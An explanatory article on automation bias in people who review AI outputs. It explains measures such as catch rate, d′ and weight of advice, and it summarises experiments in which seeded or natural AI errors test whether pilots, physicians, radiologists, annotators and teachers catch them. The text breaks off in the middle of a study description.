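# Automation bias in human review of AI outputs: do second-source checks and escalation catch seeded errors?

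## What is automation bias, and what does a reviewer of AI output do?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of looking for evidence oneself. Psychologists studying aircraft cockpits named it in the 1990s. It now also matters in healthcare, law and public administration, where organisations ask people to review an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. The review does little good if reviewers rarely notice the system's errors.

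In an invented but ordinary case, a bank uses an AI system to read companies' annual reports and fill in a form, and an employee looks over each form before the bank lends. One form shows total debt of 41.8 million, which the system took from last year's column. This year's debt is 56.3 million. The employee is the reviewer, the person who must accept, correct, reject or escalate the output before it takes effect. The annual report, one click away, is a second source, meaning evidence other than the AI output that she can use to check it. She escalates the case if she passes it to another person or a higher authority, perhaps a senior credit analyst, instead of deciding it herself.

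If she accepts the 41.8 million, she makes a commission error, which means acting on an automated output that is wrong. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not point it out. For example, a footnote in the annual report might mention a guarantee for a subsidiary's loan, but the system leaves the form's field for guarantees empty and the reviewer passes the form. Both errors are cases of over-reliance, which is accepting AI outputs that are wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting outputs that are right, as a reviewer might do for weeks after one bad figure embarrasses her. Work on automation often calls over-reliance misuse and under-reliance disuse. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, treats both as trust that does not match what the system can do.

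The bank could add an uncertainty flag to the form, which is any signal that the output may be wrong, such as a confidence score, a highlighted word, or a phrase like "I'm not sure". The usefulness of a confidence score depends on its calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual frequency of being right. Figures marked 90% should be right nine times in ten. The bank could also try cognitive forcing, an interface rule that makes the reviewer think before accepting an output, for example by having her enter her own reading of the debt before she sees the system's number. To test whether these measures help, the bank can place seeded errors, which are deliberate, known mistakes, among the outputs and count how many the review catches. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the review identifies as wrong, the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs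 that the reviewer marks as wrong, and prevalence is the share of reviewed outputs that are wrong.

### Bias, complacency and ordinary mistakes

A reviewer's acceptance of a wrong figure does not alone show automation bias. She may have opened the annual report, found the right table and misread it, as she might have done without AI. Automation bias means that she used the output in place of her own checking, and a log of accepted errors does not record whether she did. To show bias, an experimenter needs to compare reviewers with people doing the same task without the system.

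Complacency usually means watching an automated system too little because one assumes that all is well, but researchers disagree on how it differs from automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, separate the two by type of failure, with incorrect advice triggering automation bias and missing advice exposing complacency. By that definition, accepting the wrong debt figure is automation bias, and overlooking the empty guarantee field is complacency. Other researchers call both errors automation bias, and Romeo and Conti use the two terms interchangeably.

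The broad usage seems better for review work, since a reviewer who never opens the annual report misses both the wrong debt figure and the missing guarantee. The two errors still need separate names because different checks catch them. Looking up the debt figure in the report shows that it came from the wrong column, but doesn't reveal the guarantee in a footnote forty pages later. Only someone who reads beyond what the form prompts them to check would find that.

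### From control rooms to cockpits

Reviewers of AI output face a problem that predates AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described it in process plants, with examples from flight decks. Automation leaves the operator to watch that the system is working and, when it is not, to take over or call a more experienced operator. That call is an early form of escalation, and Bainbridge doubted that it would help if the supervisor who answered had not kept up his own knowledge and skill. Her main irony is that engineers install the system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure that it does the job well. She concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task," because when a computer decides faster than a person can and takes more into account, the person cannot retrace the decision as it happens and can only judge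 whether the result looks acceptable.

This argument applies less strongly to the bank's reviewer than to a plant operator, because an annual report doesn't change while she works, and she can check a debt figure against it without knowing how the system arrived at the figure. The argument applies fully when the output is a judgement, such as a credit rating built from hundreds of variables, and no document contains the right answer.

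Bainbridge noted that plants tried to keep operators attentive by having them write a log, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also warned against making the computer fail more often on purpose to keep operators attentive, because they would then stop trusting it. Anyone who plants errors in a live review has to address this objection.

In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied the question in flight simulators and laboratories. Skitka describes the cleanest of their experiments in *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention, while also pressing buttons when the aircraft passed points on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of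 them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid was not completely reliable and that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six, though the correct information was on the same screen the whole time. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses in six works out to 59%.) The wrong directives caused more errors. Aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six, nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

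The control group makes the result convincing for omission errors. Both groups faced identical events, so general inattention cannot explain the gap. The commission figure has no such comparison, because the control group received no directives to follow. The participants were also students with little at stake who were operating a joystick at the same time, whereas reviewing is the main job of the bank's reviewer. However, her second source takes more effort to consult than a gauge in the next quadrant of the screen.

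### Why people defer

A likely cause of automation bias is that people want to save effort. Looking things up takes time, the system has already supplied an answer, and psychologists have long described people as "cognitive misers" who avoid thinking where they can. But someone who makes a commission error may have either never looked at the contrary evidence or looked at it and given the machine's answer more weight. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with a questionnaire. Seventy students imagined themselves as pilots with an engine failing. The computer's instruction was to shut down engine 1, while the gauges pointed to engine 2. Each student chose between the engines in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of the computer, that of the gauges, and the distance to the nearest airport.

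On a scale from −1 (following the gauges) to +1 (following the computer), the average questionnaire choice was 0.01. That average combined two clusters of people, one leaning towards the computer and one towards the gauges. Most people chose whichever source had the higher stated reliability. Skitka inferred that the students in the simulator had failed to look at the gauges, rather than weighing and dismissing them. The inference is plausible but indirect, because a questionnaire differs from a simulator in many ways besides the visibility of the gauges, and few reviewers receive exact reliability figures for the system and the source document.

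Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) develop the same idea more fully in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and argued that the two overlap, with attention central to both. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The automated task needs little intervention most of the time, so the person attends more to the manual work. This usually does no harm, and it becomes a habit. When the aid fails, the person is looking elsewhere, or looks at the evidence without taking it in. This explanation fits the joystick experiment very well. It is less clear how far it applies to someone with a single task, though Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review that found automation bias in single-task settings too and linked it to how hard the output is to verify.

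Another explanation for automation bias is trust, which a system earns by being right for months. Romeo and Conti name reliability as the strongest influence on trust and say that the first failure is especially damaging. Skitka's data don't fit this neatly, because her aided students relied heavily on a system that they believed was worse than it was. They thought that the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, and they underestimated its directives by a similar margin. However, they gave these estimates after the session, when some had presumably noticed failures. Skitka also reports a negative correlation between students' errors and the share of events they thought the aid got wrong. If that describes the measure correctly, students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors, as the trust explanation predicts. But Skitka states the opposite, that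 the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors.

Diffused responsibility is a more social explanation, in which the reviewer is less careful because the system is monitoring for errors, and the system's owner is less careful because there is a reviewer. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission and commission errors. In a further experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found that the second person reduced neither kind of error. We would expect this result if each partner relied on the other, but the co-pilots also had a sheet of multiplication problems to work through, so the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

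Evidence from professionals is similar but not conclusive. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots used to computerised displays in airline-type cockpit scenarios and made some of them accountable for their performance. The assigned accountability had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel responsible and to check. The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had never appeared but would have been expected. A reviewer's sincere statement that she checked the source is therefore weak evidence that she did.

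### When accepting is a reasonable bet

The remaining explanation is that there is little bias. If the system is nearly always right, accepting its output is often the correct decision given what the reviewer knows.

Let p be the chance that a figure is wrong, d the chance that opening the annual report reveals the error, L the loss if a wrong figure goes through, and c the effort of opening the report. Checking is worthwhile when p × d × L is greater than c. Suppose 2% of figures are wrong, a check takes three minutes, and checks always reveal the error. Checking is then worthwhile only if the loss from a wrong figure is equivalent to more than 150 minutes of somebody's time. Below that, a reviewer who accepts every figure is behaving sensibly, and she will be right 98% of the time.

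Her catch rate, though, is zero. Every wrong figure still reaches the loan decision, now with her signature. The bank hired her to catch the 2% of figures that are wrong, and a policy that is sound for the average figure misses all of them. Her incentives also differ from the bank's, because c is her own time, while most of L falls on the bank or its customers. If checking isn't worthwhile even counting the bank's whole loss, it makes more sense to drop the review or check a sample than to keep a reviewer who accepts by default.

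The reviewer estimates p from experience, but if she does not open the source, she seldom finds out that a figure was wrong. After hundreds of acceptances with no visible consequence, her estimate drifts down however often the system is wrong. Accepting figures unchecked can therefore still look like a reasonable bet long after a change in the reports or the system has made it a bad one.

An overall score can hide all this, as it did for the students in Skitka's study. Students with the aid got 88.67 of the 100 events right, almost the same as the aid's own 88, while students without it got 83.68, so the aid helped overall. Aided students got about eleven more of the 88 ordinary events right than unaided students did, but about six fewer of the twelve on which the aid failed.

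## How do seeded errors measure whether a review works?

The bank can't tell how well its reviewer does her job just from how often her final decision is right or how often she agrees with the AI. Both rates can be very high even when she catches none of the AI's errors.

The reviewer who accepts every figure is again right 98% of the time if 20 of 1,000 figures are wrong. Her colleague checks the figures against the annual reports and catches 16 of the 20 errors, but she also rejects 49 correct figures, perhaps because some reports state debt in two ways. She is right on 947 figures, or 94.7%. If the bank judged the two by accuracy, it would prefer the reviewer who checked nothing. Accuracy gives every figure the same weight, and 98% of these figures are correct. It also counts rejecting a correct figure, which causes a needless query, as equal to accepting a wrong one, which can lead to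 a bad loan.

Agreement with the AI is an even poorer guide to whether a review works. A reviewer who agrees with 98% of the figures may have rejected the 20 wrong ones, or she may have rejected 20 correct ones and let every error through. Agreement can also distort the evaluation of the AI. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with 410 annotators on labelling tasks with several plausible answers. They warn that people who review a language model's labels can produce a different spread of labels than they would alone. Anyone who then grades the model against those labels is partly comparing it with itself. The bank would make the same mistake if it counted a figure as correct because a reviewer had accepted it.

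### The two-by-two table

The bank needs to know two things about each figure, namely whether it was wrong and what the reviewer did with it. For the colleague who opened the reports, the counts are:

| | Figure is wrong | Figure is right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects it | 16 (caught) | 49 (false alarms) |
| Reviewer accepts it | 4 (missed) | 931 (rightly accepted) |
| Total | 20 | 980 |

The columns give the reviewer's catch rate, 16 out of 20 (80%), and her false alarm rate, 49 out of 980 (5%). The reviewer who accepts everything scores 0% on both. The top row shows that only 16 of the 65 rejections, about one in four, concern a real error, so a senior analyst who receives the rejected forms will mostly be checking correct figures.

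An ordinary log records what the reviewer did but not which figures were wrong, so it can't be used to sort figures into these columns. Seeding fills in the left column, because someone at the bank planted the errors and kept a list. The right column needs figures that someone has verified as correct, since otherwise an apparent false alarm may be a natural error that the reviewer was right to reject. Seeds alone are not enough, because a reviewer who rejected every form would catch all of them.

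### Better detection or a lower threshold

A reviewer can raise her catch rate by getting better at telling wrong figures from right ones, or simply by rejecting more figures. Psychologists separate these two causes with signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. In this model, the reviewer feels some amount of suspicion about each figure and rejects it when her suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong figures arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap because some errors look plausible and some correct figures look odd.

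Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong figures and the average for right ones, measured in standard deviations. If suspicion follows a normal curve of the same width in both groups, then

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For the reviewer in the table, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 2.49. Her threshold is minus half the sum of the same two values, which comes to 0.40. Zero would mean no leaning either way, and a positive value means that she is reluctant to call a figure wrong.

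Suppose that after a training course she catches 95% of errors and has a false alarm rate of 20%. Her d′ is still 2.49, but her threshold has fallen to −0.40. She has become more suspicious but no better at telling wrong figures from right ones. Among the bank's 1,000 figures, she would catch three more errors and raise 147 more false alarms. That might be a good trade if missed errors are very expensive, but the bank should make it knowingly. Reviewers' thresholds tend to rise when errors are rare.

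The model fits poorly when a reviewer misses errors mainly because she doesn't check the sources. Suppose she opens 80% of the annual reports, reads those perfectly, and accepts the other figures without checking them. She catches about 80% of the errors and raises no false alarms. Her d′ is infinite because z(0) is minus infinity, even though she misses about a fifth of the errors. A record of which sources she opened would explain her misses much better than d′ or the threshold.

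### Did the AI change the reviewer's mind?

A missed error does not by itself show automation bias. To test for it, researchers can compare reviewers with people who work without the system, or compare one person's judgement before and after seeing the system's advice.

One measure is the negative consultation, in which wrong advice overturns a person's own correct judgement. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) counted these among 28 pathology experts for their paper *Stuck on Suggestions*. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in view. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells. For example, if the true value was 35%, an expert who estimated 30% alone but 20% after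 seeing the AI's estimate of 15% was counted as a negative consultation.

Rosbach and colleagues report that about 7% of all AI-assisted estimates were negative consultations. Many of the estimates could never have become negative consultations, because the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. Suppose, hypothetically, that the AI was wrong in a fifth of cases, and that the experts alone were right in three quarters of those. Then only 15% of the estimates were at risk, and a rate of 7% would mean that the experts abandoned a correct answer in nearly half of them. The rate therefore means little unless we also know how many estimates were at risk. Some experts would also have changed their answers after two weeks even without AI, and the study had no second unaided round to measure how many.

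For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the distance available:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. Moving down to 10% would give −0.5, and overshooting to 60% would give 2. The measure is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice and erratic when the two are close. For example, a first estimate of 20%, advice of 21% and a final answer of 25% give a weight of 5.

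Researchers often clip values outside the range from 0 to 1, which can hide strong reactions. Rosbach and colleagues instead divided the size of the person's move by the sum of that move and the remaining distance to the advice, which always gives a value within the range. But this version ignores direction. The pathologist who went from 20% down to 10%, away from the AI's 40%, would score 0.25, as if she had moved a quarter of the way towards it.

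A high weight of advice can be reasonable. Rosbach and colleagues cite work suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is generally sensible when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. They also cite an average of about 0.3 in general research on advice, and 0.54 among general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI. Neither average shows over-reliance by itself. To detect over-reliance, an experimenter needs to know when the advice was wrong and compare the weight people gave to wrong advice with the weight they gave to right advice. Someone who moves halfway toward the advice in both cases isn't telling good advice from bad.

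Both measures also require the person to make their own judgement first. Asking for it during the review is a form of cognitive forcing, so the bank would be measuring a more careful review than it normally runs. Collecting it in a separate session, as in the pathology study, avoids this but doubles the work.

### How precise is a catch rate?

If the reviewer catches 16 of 20 seeds, her catch rate is 80%, but a different 20 seeds might have given 70% or 90%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty for a proportion from a small sample. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of seeds and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

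[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.8 and n = 20, this gives 0.75 ± 0.17, or about 58% to 92%, so the bank can't tell whether the reviewer misses two errors in five or one in twelve. If she had caught all 20 seeds, the interval would still run from 84% to 100%. If she had caught 160 of 200, it would run from 74% to 85%. If a team catches 16 of 20 seeds in March and 13 of 20 in April, the drop is very weak evidence that its reviewing has got worse.

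The formula also assumes that each catch or miss is independent. If five reviewers each see the same four seeds, there are 20 results but only four distinct errors, and one obvious seed can lift everyone's score. The interval then understates the uncertainty about how the team would handle other errors.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Seeding can also give an estimate of how many natural errors remain, and software testers use it for this purpose. They plant known bugs in a program, let other testers search for bugs, and see what proportion of the planted ones turn up. Suppose that the bank plants 20 errors in a batch of forms. Its reviewers catch 16 of them and also find 40 natural errors. If they found 80% of the natural errors too, the batch contained

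40 × 20/16 = 50

natural errors, of which 10 are still there.

Because the catch rate is uncertain, so is the number of undetected errors. At a 92% catch rate, the batch would have contained about 44 natural errors, and at 58% about 69, so anywhere from about 4 to 29 could remain undetected. More seeds would narrow that range, but the estimate would still rest on a larger assumption, that natural errors are exactly as hard to find as the planted ones.

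### A test with emissions tables

An experiment on data annotation shows that this assumption can fail badly. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 people to check values that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports, a task much like the bank's. Each screen showed a table from a report and a sentence giving, for example, the company's 2020 emissions "according to the AI", and participants judged whether the value was correct. The second source was therefore already on the screen, along with the rules for deciding which values counted.

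In the preprint *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) wrote the suggested values by hand rather than using a working AI. They modelled the errors on ones that language models had made in earlier work with the same kind of table. Experts had already established the right answers. The participants were US residents recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and everyone saw the same ten tables.

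The catch rate depended heavily on the type of error. Annotators caught 82% of digit errors, such as a number with two digits confused. They caught about 77% of errors where the AI's value was a real number from the wrong cell, for a different year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of errors that they had to apply the annotation rules to detect.

Now suppose that the bank's 20 seeds are digit errors, of which reviewers catch 16, and that the 40 natural errors they find all require knowing the rules to spot. At a catch rate of 31%, finding 40 implies about 129 natural errors in the batch, so reviewers have missed about 89. The seeding estimate is only 10. Digit errors are easy to choose as seeds because anyone can produce them in a minute, but relying on them can lead to this kind of underestimate. Estimating each type of error separately would be safer, although it needs seeds of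 every type and leaves fewer seeds for each.

The three percentages also need some caution, because each rests on very few tables. The sample of people was large, but at most seven of the ten tables contained an error. One peculiar report may have strongly affected the 31% figure. In another table, from BlackBerry, the AI's value was correct, but recognizing this required knowing two different ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and 79% of annotators raised a false alarm. A reviewer who lacks the knowledge to judge a figure can miss an error or raise a false alarm, and more diligence won't help her much.

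### Typing a correction, and other influences

Beck and colleagues also randomly varied three features of the task. Half the annotators had to type the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's, while the rest only had to mark it as incorrect. The AI's values in the first three tables were either all correct or all wrong. Half the annotators could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored everyone on the remaining seven tables, in which four of the AI's values were wrong and three were right.

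Having to type a correction made annotators reject fewer values. In the preprint's simple comparison of the groups, annotators who had to type missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% for those who did not. A manager who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the extra step had improved the review, even though more errors got through.

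The gain in accuracy is doubtful. It is statistically significant in the simple comparison (p = 0.028) but disappears in the preprint's regression, which adjusts for annotators' characteristics and the time they spent. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation containing an earlier version of the study, reports the coefficients. For annotators with no bonus and three correct opening tables, having to type a correction significantly lowered the odds of a false alarm, by about a fifth, but did not significantly change accuracy or missed errors. The evidence that typing discourages rejections is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people accept more errors. In signal detection terms, this looks like a higher threshold for rejecting, with little sign of a change in sensitivity.

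The effect is small, but the bank should take it seriously because so many review forms let reviewers accept a value with one click but require a correct value, and perhaps an explanation, to reject it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person judge the values and another correct the rejected ones.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the annotators had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those with less favourable views of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also raised more false alarms. In the dissertation's regression, the odds of accepting a wrong value were about 38% higher for annotators whose liking for AI was at or above the median than for those below it.

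Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. This is hard to reconcile with the dissertation's table, where the time annotators spent and some differences between ethnic groups have larger coefficients. Attitudes were also not randomly assigned, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that help them find errors.

The sceptics' advantage in accuracy also depends on the share of values that were wrong in the experiment. Suppose a sceptic catches 10 percentage points more of the errors than an enthusiast, but also wrongly flags 4 points more of the correct values. With four wrong values in seven, her accuracy is 4 points higher. At the bank, where 2% of figures are wrong, it would be nearly 4 points lower. She would still catch more errors there, which may be what the bank wants, but a finding that sceptics are "more accurate"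 doesn't carry over to work where errors are rare.

The bonus had no meaningful effect. It may have been too small, or too few people may have thought they could reach the top 10%. Or perhaps annotators were already doing their best and often didn't know the answer, which fits the low score on errors that required the rules to catch.

Starting with three wrong AI values instead of three correct ones made no meaningful difference either. This is surprising if early failures damage trust as much as Romeo and Conti's review suggests. But annotators lose trust in the AI only if they notice its errors, and those who missed the early ones had no reason to become more careful. Beck and colleagues suggest that annotators may have already held firm views about AI, or may have judged each table afresh.

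Time spent was a poor predictor of whether an annotator had found an error. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with wrong values and 55 on screens with right ones, and their total time was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy. However, in the regression the fastest quarter of annotators missed more errors than everyone else, while the other three quarters differed little from one another. A manager could reasonably use time to identify people who rush, but spending longer than that seems to improve accuracy little.

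Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the failure to catch errors was due to the AI. It does measure how well this review catches errors of several types, which is what the bank wants to know.

### Tests that change the reviewer

A reviewer who knows that the bank is planting errors this week will probably open more annual reports than usual. Her catch rate then shows what she can do when she is trying, and her ordinary work may be worse. A low catch rate is still useful. Beck's annotators had to answer "Is this correct?" on every screen, with the table in front of them, and they still missed about seven in ten of the errors that depended on the rules. Reminding them to pay attention probably wouldn't fix that.

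Seeded errors can also be recognizable as planted. If the AI normally copies figures exactly and a planted figure has a misplaced decimal point, a reviewer may learn to spot the style of the planted errors instead of checking the source. Modelling seeds on real failures, as Beck and colleagues did, reduces this risk. Rosbach and colleagues avoided it by using a working AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of their images and made substantial errors on the rest. But researchers can't choose which errors a working system makes, and they need a verified answer for every case.

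Planting wrong values also doesn't test whether reviewers catch omissions. Every error in the emissions experiment was a wrong value displayed on screen for people to check. To test whether its reviewer would notice a missing guarantee, the bank would have to delete a real one from a form and see whether she looked for it in the annual report.

Finally, the number of seeds can change how people review. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Users looked for blasts, or cancerous white blood cells. They received feedback and a ranking based on the third of the images that had known answers. Blasts always made up 20% of the remaining images, which came without feedback.

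The researchers varied only the known images, making blasts 20% of them for some users and 50% for others. The share of blasts in these test images changed how users judged the rest. Users who saw more blasts in the test images missed fewer blasts in the other images and raised more false alarms.

These users were not reviewing AI outputs, and seeds without feedback might have had a weaker effect. But if a bank plants many errors and immediately tells reviewers which ones they missed, it could well make them more suspicious and so measure a higher catch rate than in an ordinary month. Using fewer seeds disturbs the work less but makes the estimate less precise. To keep 200 seeds to 2% of the figures, the bank needs 10,000 figures, and even then, adding the seeds to the natural errors doubles the share of figures that are wrong.

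## How often do reviewers accept wrong AI output?

Trained people accept wrong AI output often enough to undermine a review, though the rates vary widely between experiments. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one of the clearest tests, a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included judging the output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

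Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a raw gap of 11.6 percentage points. The adjusted gap, which estimates the difference if the groups were alike in other respects, such as experience, was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). With 22 physicians in each group, one group could easily be slightly stronger by chance. The larger adjusted gap suggests that the group with flawed advice was stronger, and that the raw gap therefore understates the harm from that advice.

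The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group given error-free advice and 76.1% in the group given some flawed advice. This 14-point gap understates the effect of the planted errors, because three of the six cases in the second group came with correct advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 29 points. The effect was probably larger still among physicians who read a wrong recommendation, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

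The trial is small. The registration document, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 enrolled physicians, but the results cover 44. The trial also used only three planted errors, so one unusually persuasive error could account for much of the result.

### Harm from bad advice, or the loss of good advice?

The trial had no group working without ChatGPT. Correct advice probably helped some physicians reach a diagnosis they would otherwise have missed, and the physicians with flawed advice lost that help in three cases. The gap between the groups therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with the lost benefit of correct advice.

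An experiment can separate the two if people answer first and see the AI's answer afterwards. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer with cited sources from CORA, an AI system that searches medical texts before it responds, and could change their mind. The researchers planted no errors, because CORA made enough of its own. Their published counts imply that it was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or one in eight, and give the following results:

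| | AI right (644 decisions) | AI wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing the AI's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Physician right after seeing it | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

After the physicians saw the AI's answers, they were 56 points less accurate on questions the AI got wrong than on those it got right. About 21 points of this gap existed before they saw the answers, because the questions the AI got wrong were also harder for physicians. The AI's right answers widened the gap by another 16 points by raising physicians' accuracy. Its wrong answers lowered their accuracy by about 18 points, and only this part of the gap is harm from accepting wrong output.

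Both groups in Qazi's trial saw the same six patients, so difficulty can't explain the 14-point gap between them. But the gap may not all be harm from wrong AI output. If help and harm were about as large as in dermatology, roughly half the gap would come from not having the help of correct output, though this is a guess based on a different task.

### Does expertise protect reviewers?

An older experiment with radiologists found a much larger effect. In *Automation bias in mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists an AI system's suggested ratings as they rated breast X-rays on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers simulated the AI and made 12 of its 40 suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least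 experienced chose correctly 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and the most experienced 46%.

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists lost more than a third of their accuracy. These figures compare accuracy under wrong advice with accuracy under correct advice, so some of the drop comes from losing the help that correct advice gives. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats findings from simulated reading experiments, and from trials without the necessary comparison group, as hypotheses that need confirming.

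*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of breast imaging, found a sharper divide. It tested 20 radiology residents on 15 invented cases, which ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote as text reports and two radiologists checked. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible AI estimate of the cancer risk and one with a wrong estimate at least 33 percentage points away. Every resident saw one version of each case, and half of all the estimates were wrong.

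Residents in their first three years chose the right management, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3% of cases with a sensible estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. Accuracy barely changed for residents in years four and five, from 90.7% to 89.3%. The most worrying result was in the cancer cases, where the junior residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%, although each percentage rests on 25 answers.

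Many of the residents seem to have suspected the wrong estimates. Their median confidence in the AI's estimate, on a five-point scale, was 4 for sensible estimates and 2 for wrong ones. Some still acted on estimates that their own reading contradicted. In the wrong-estimate cases, some answers put the patient in the correct BI-RADS group, but in 19.4% of those answers the resident chose the management that the wrong estimate implied.

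The study can't show that senior staff are safe, because the senior residents had both more years of training and a completed rotation in breast radiology, and the benefit could come from either. The cases also described the findings in words, so a resident who knew the rules could work out the category from the text, whereas Dratsch's radiologists had to find and interpret the abnormality themselves. Expertise probably protects a reviewer to the extent that it lets her reach the answer without the AI. For the bank, the relevant expertise is knowing how companies report debt, which is different from seniority or being good with computers.

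### Would they have accepted the same mistake from a colleague?

Reviewers also let their colleagues' mistakes through, so some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary reluctance to overrule someone. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI grader. The mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had four of five answers right and the fair mark was 8, while in the lenient version, the student had only one right and the fair mark was 2. Teachers could see on the screen which answers were right, so they could work out the fair mark with simple arithmetic.

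Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points out. In the harsh version, teachers were 1.39 points out on average when the mark came from a colleague and 1.59 when it came from the AI. The raw difference is about 14%, rising to 22% after adjustment for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. In the lenient version, teachers were 1.93 points out on average with the colleague's mark and 1.81 with the AI's, and the difference was not significant.

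The AI label made teachers slightly worse at correcting harsh marks. Even when the mark carried a colleague's name, teachers' final marks were still nearly half as far from the fair mark as the original ones, and they did worse with lenient marks. A comparison with human-labelled output therefore shows how much of a review's weakness would remain if a person had produced the output. It also matters that the teachers had almost no stake in the task. They reviewed one imaginary exercise, and completing the survey earned a €0.50 donation to charity.

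The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was larger among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, those in the humanities and those who felt confident with technology. Teaching experience made no significant difference. Goulas and colleagues warn that some of these subgroup differences are uncertain, but the pattern does not support the idea that people comfortable with technology are better at reviewing AI.

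Their explanation for the result is less convincing. They attribute about 73% of the effect on harsh marks to teachers seeing the AI as a more competent grader, but teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI in both versions. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may partly have been justifying their choice.

### Learning from results

In most of these experiments, reviewers never learn whether the AI was right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 105 doctors evidence as they treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels meant nothing, and in both groups 70% of treated patients and 20%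 of untreated patients recovered.

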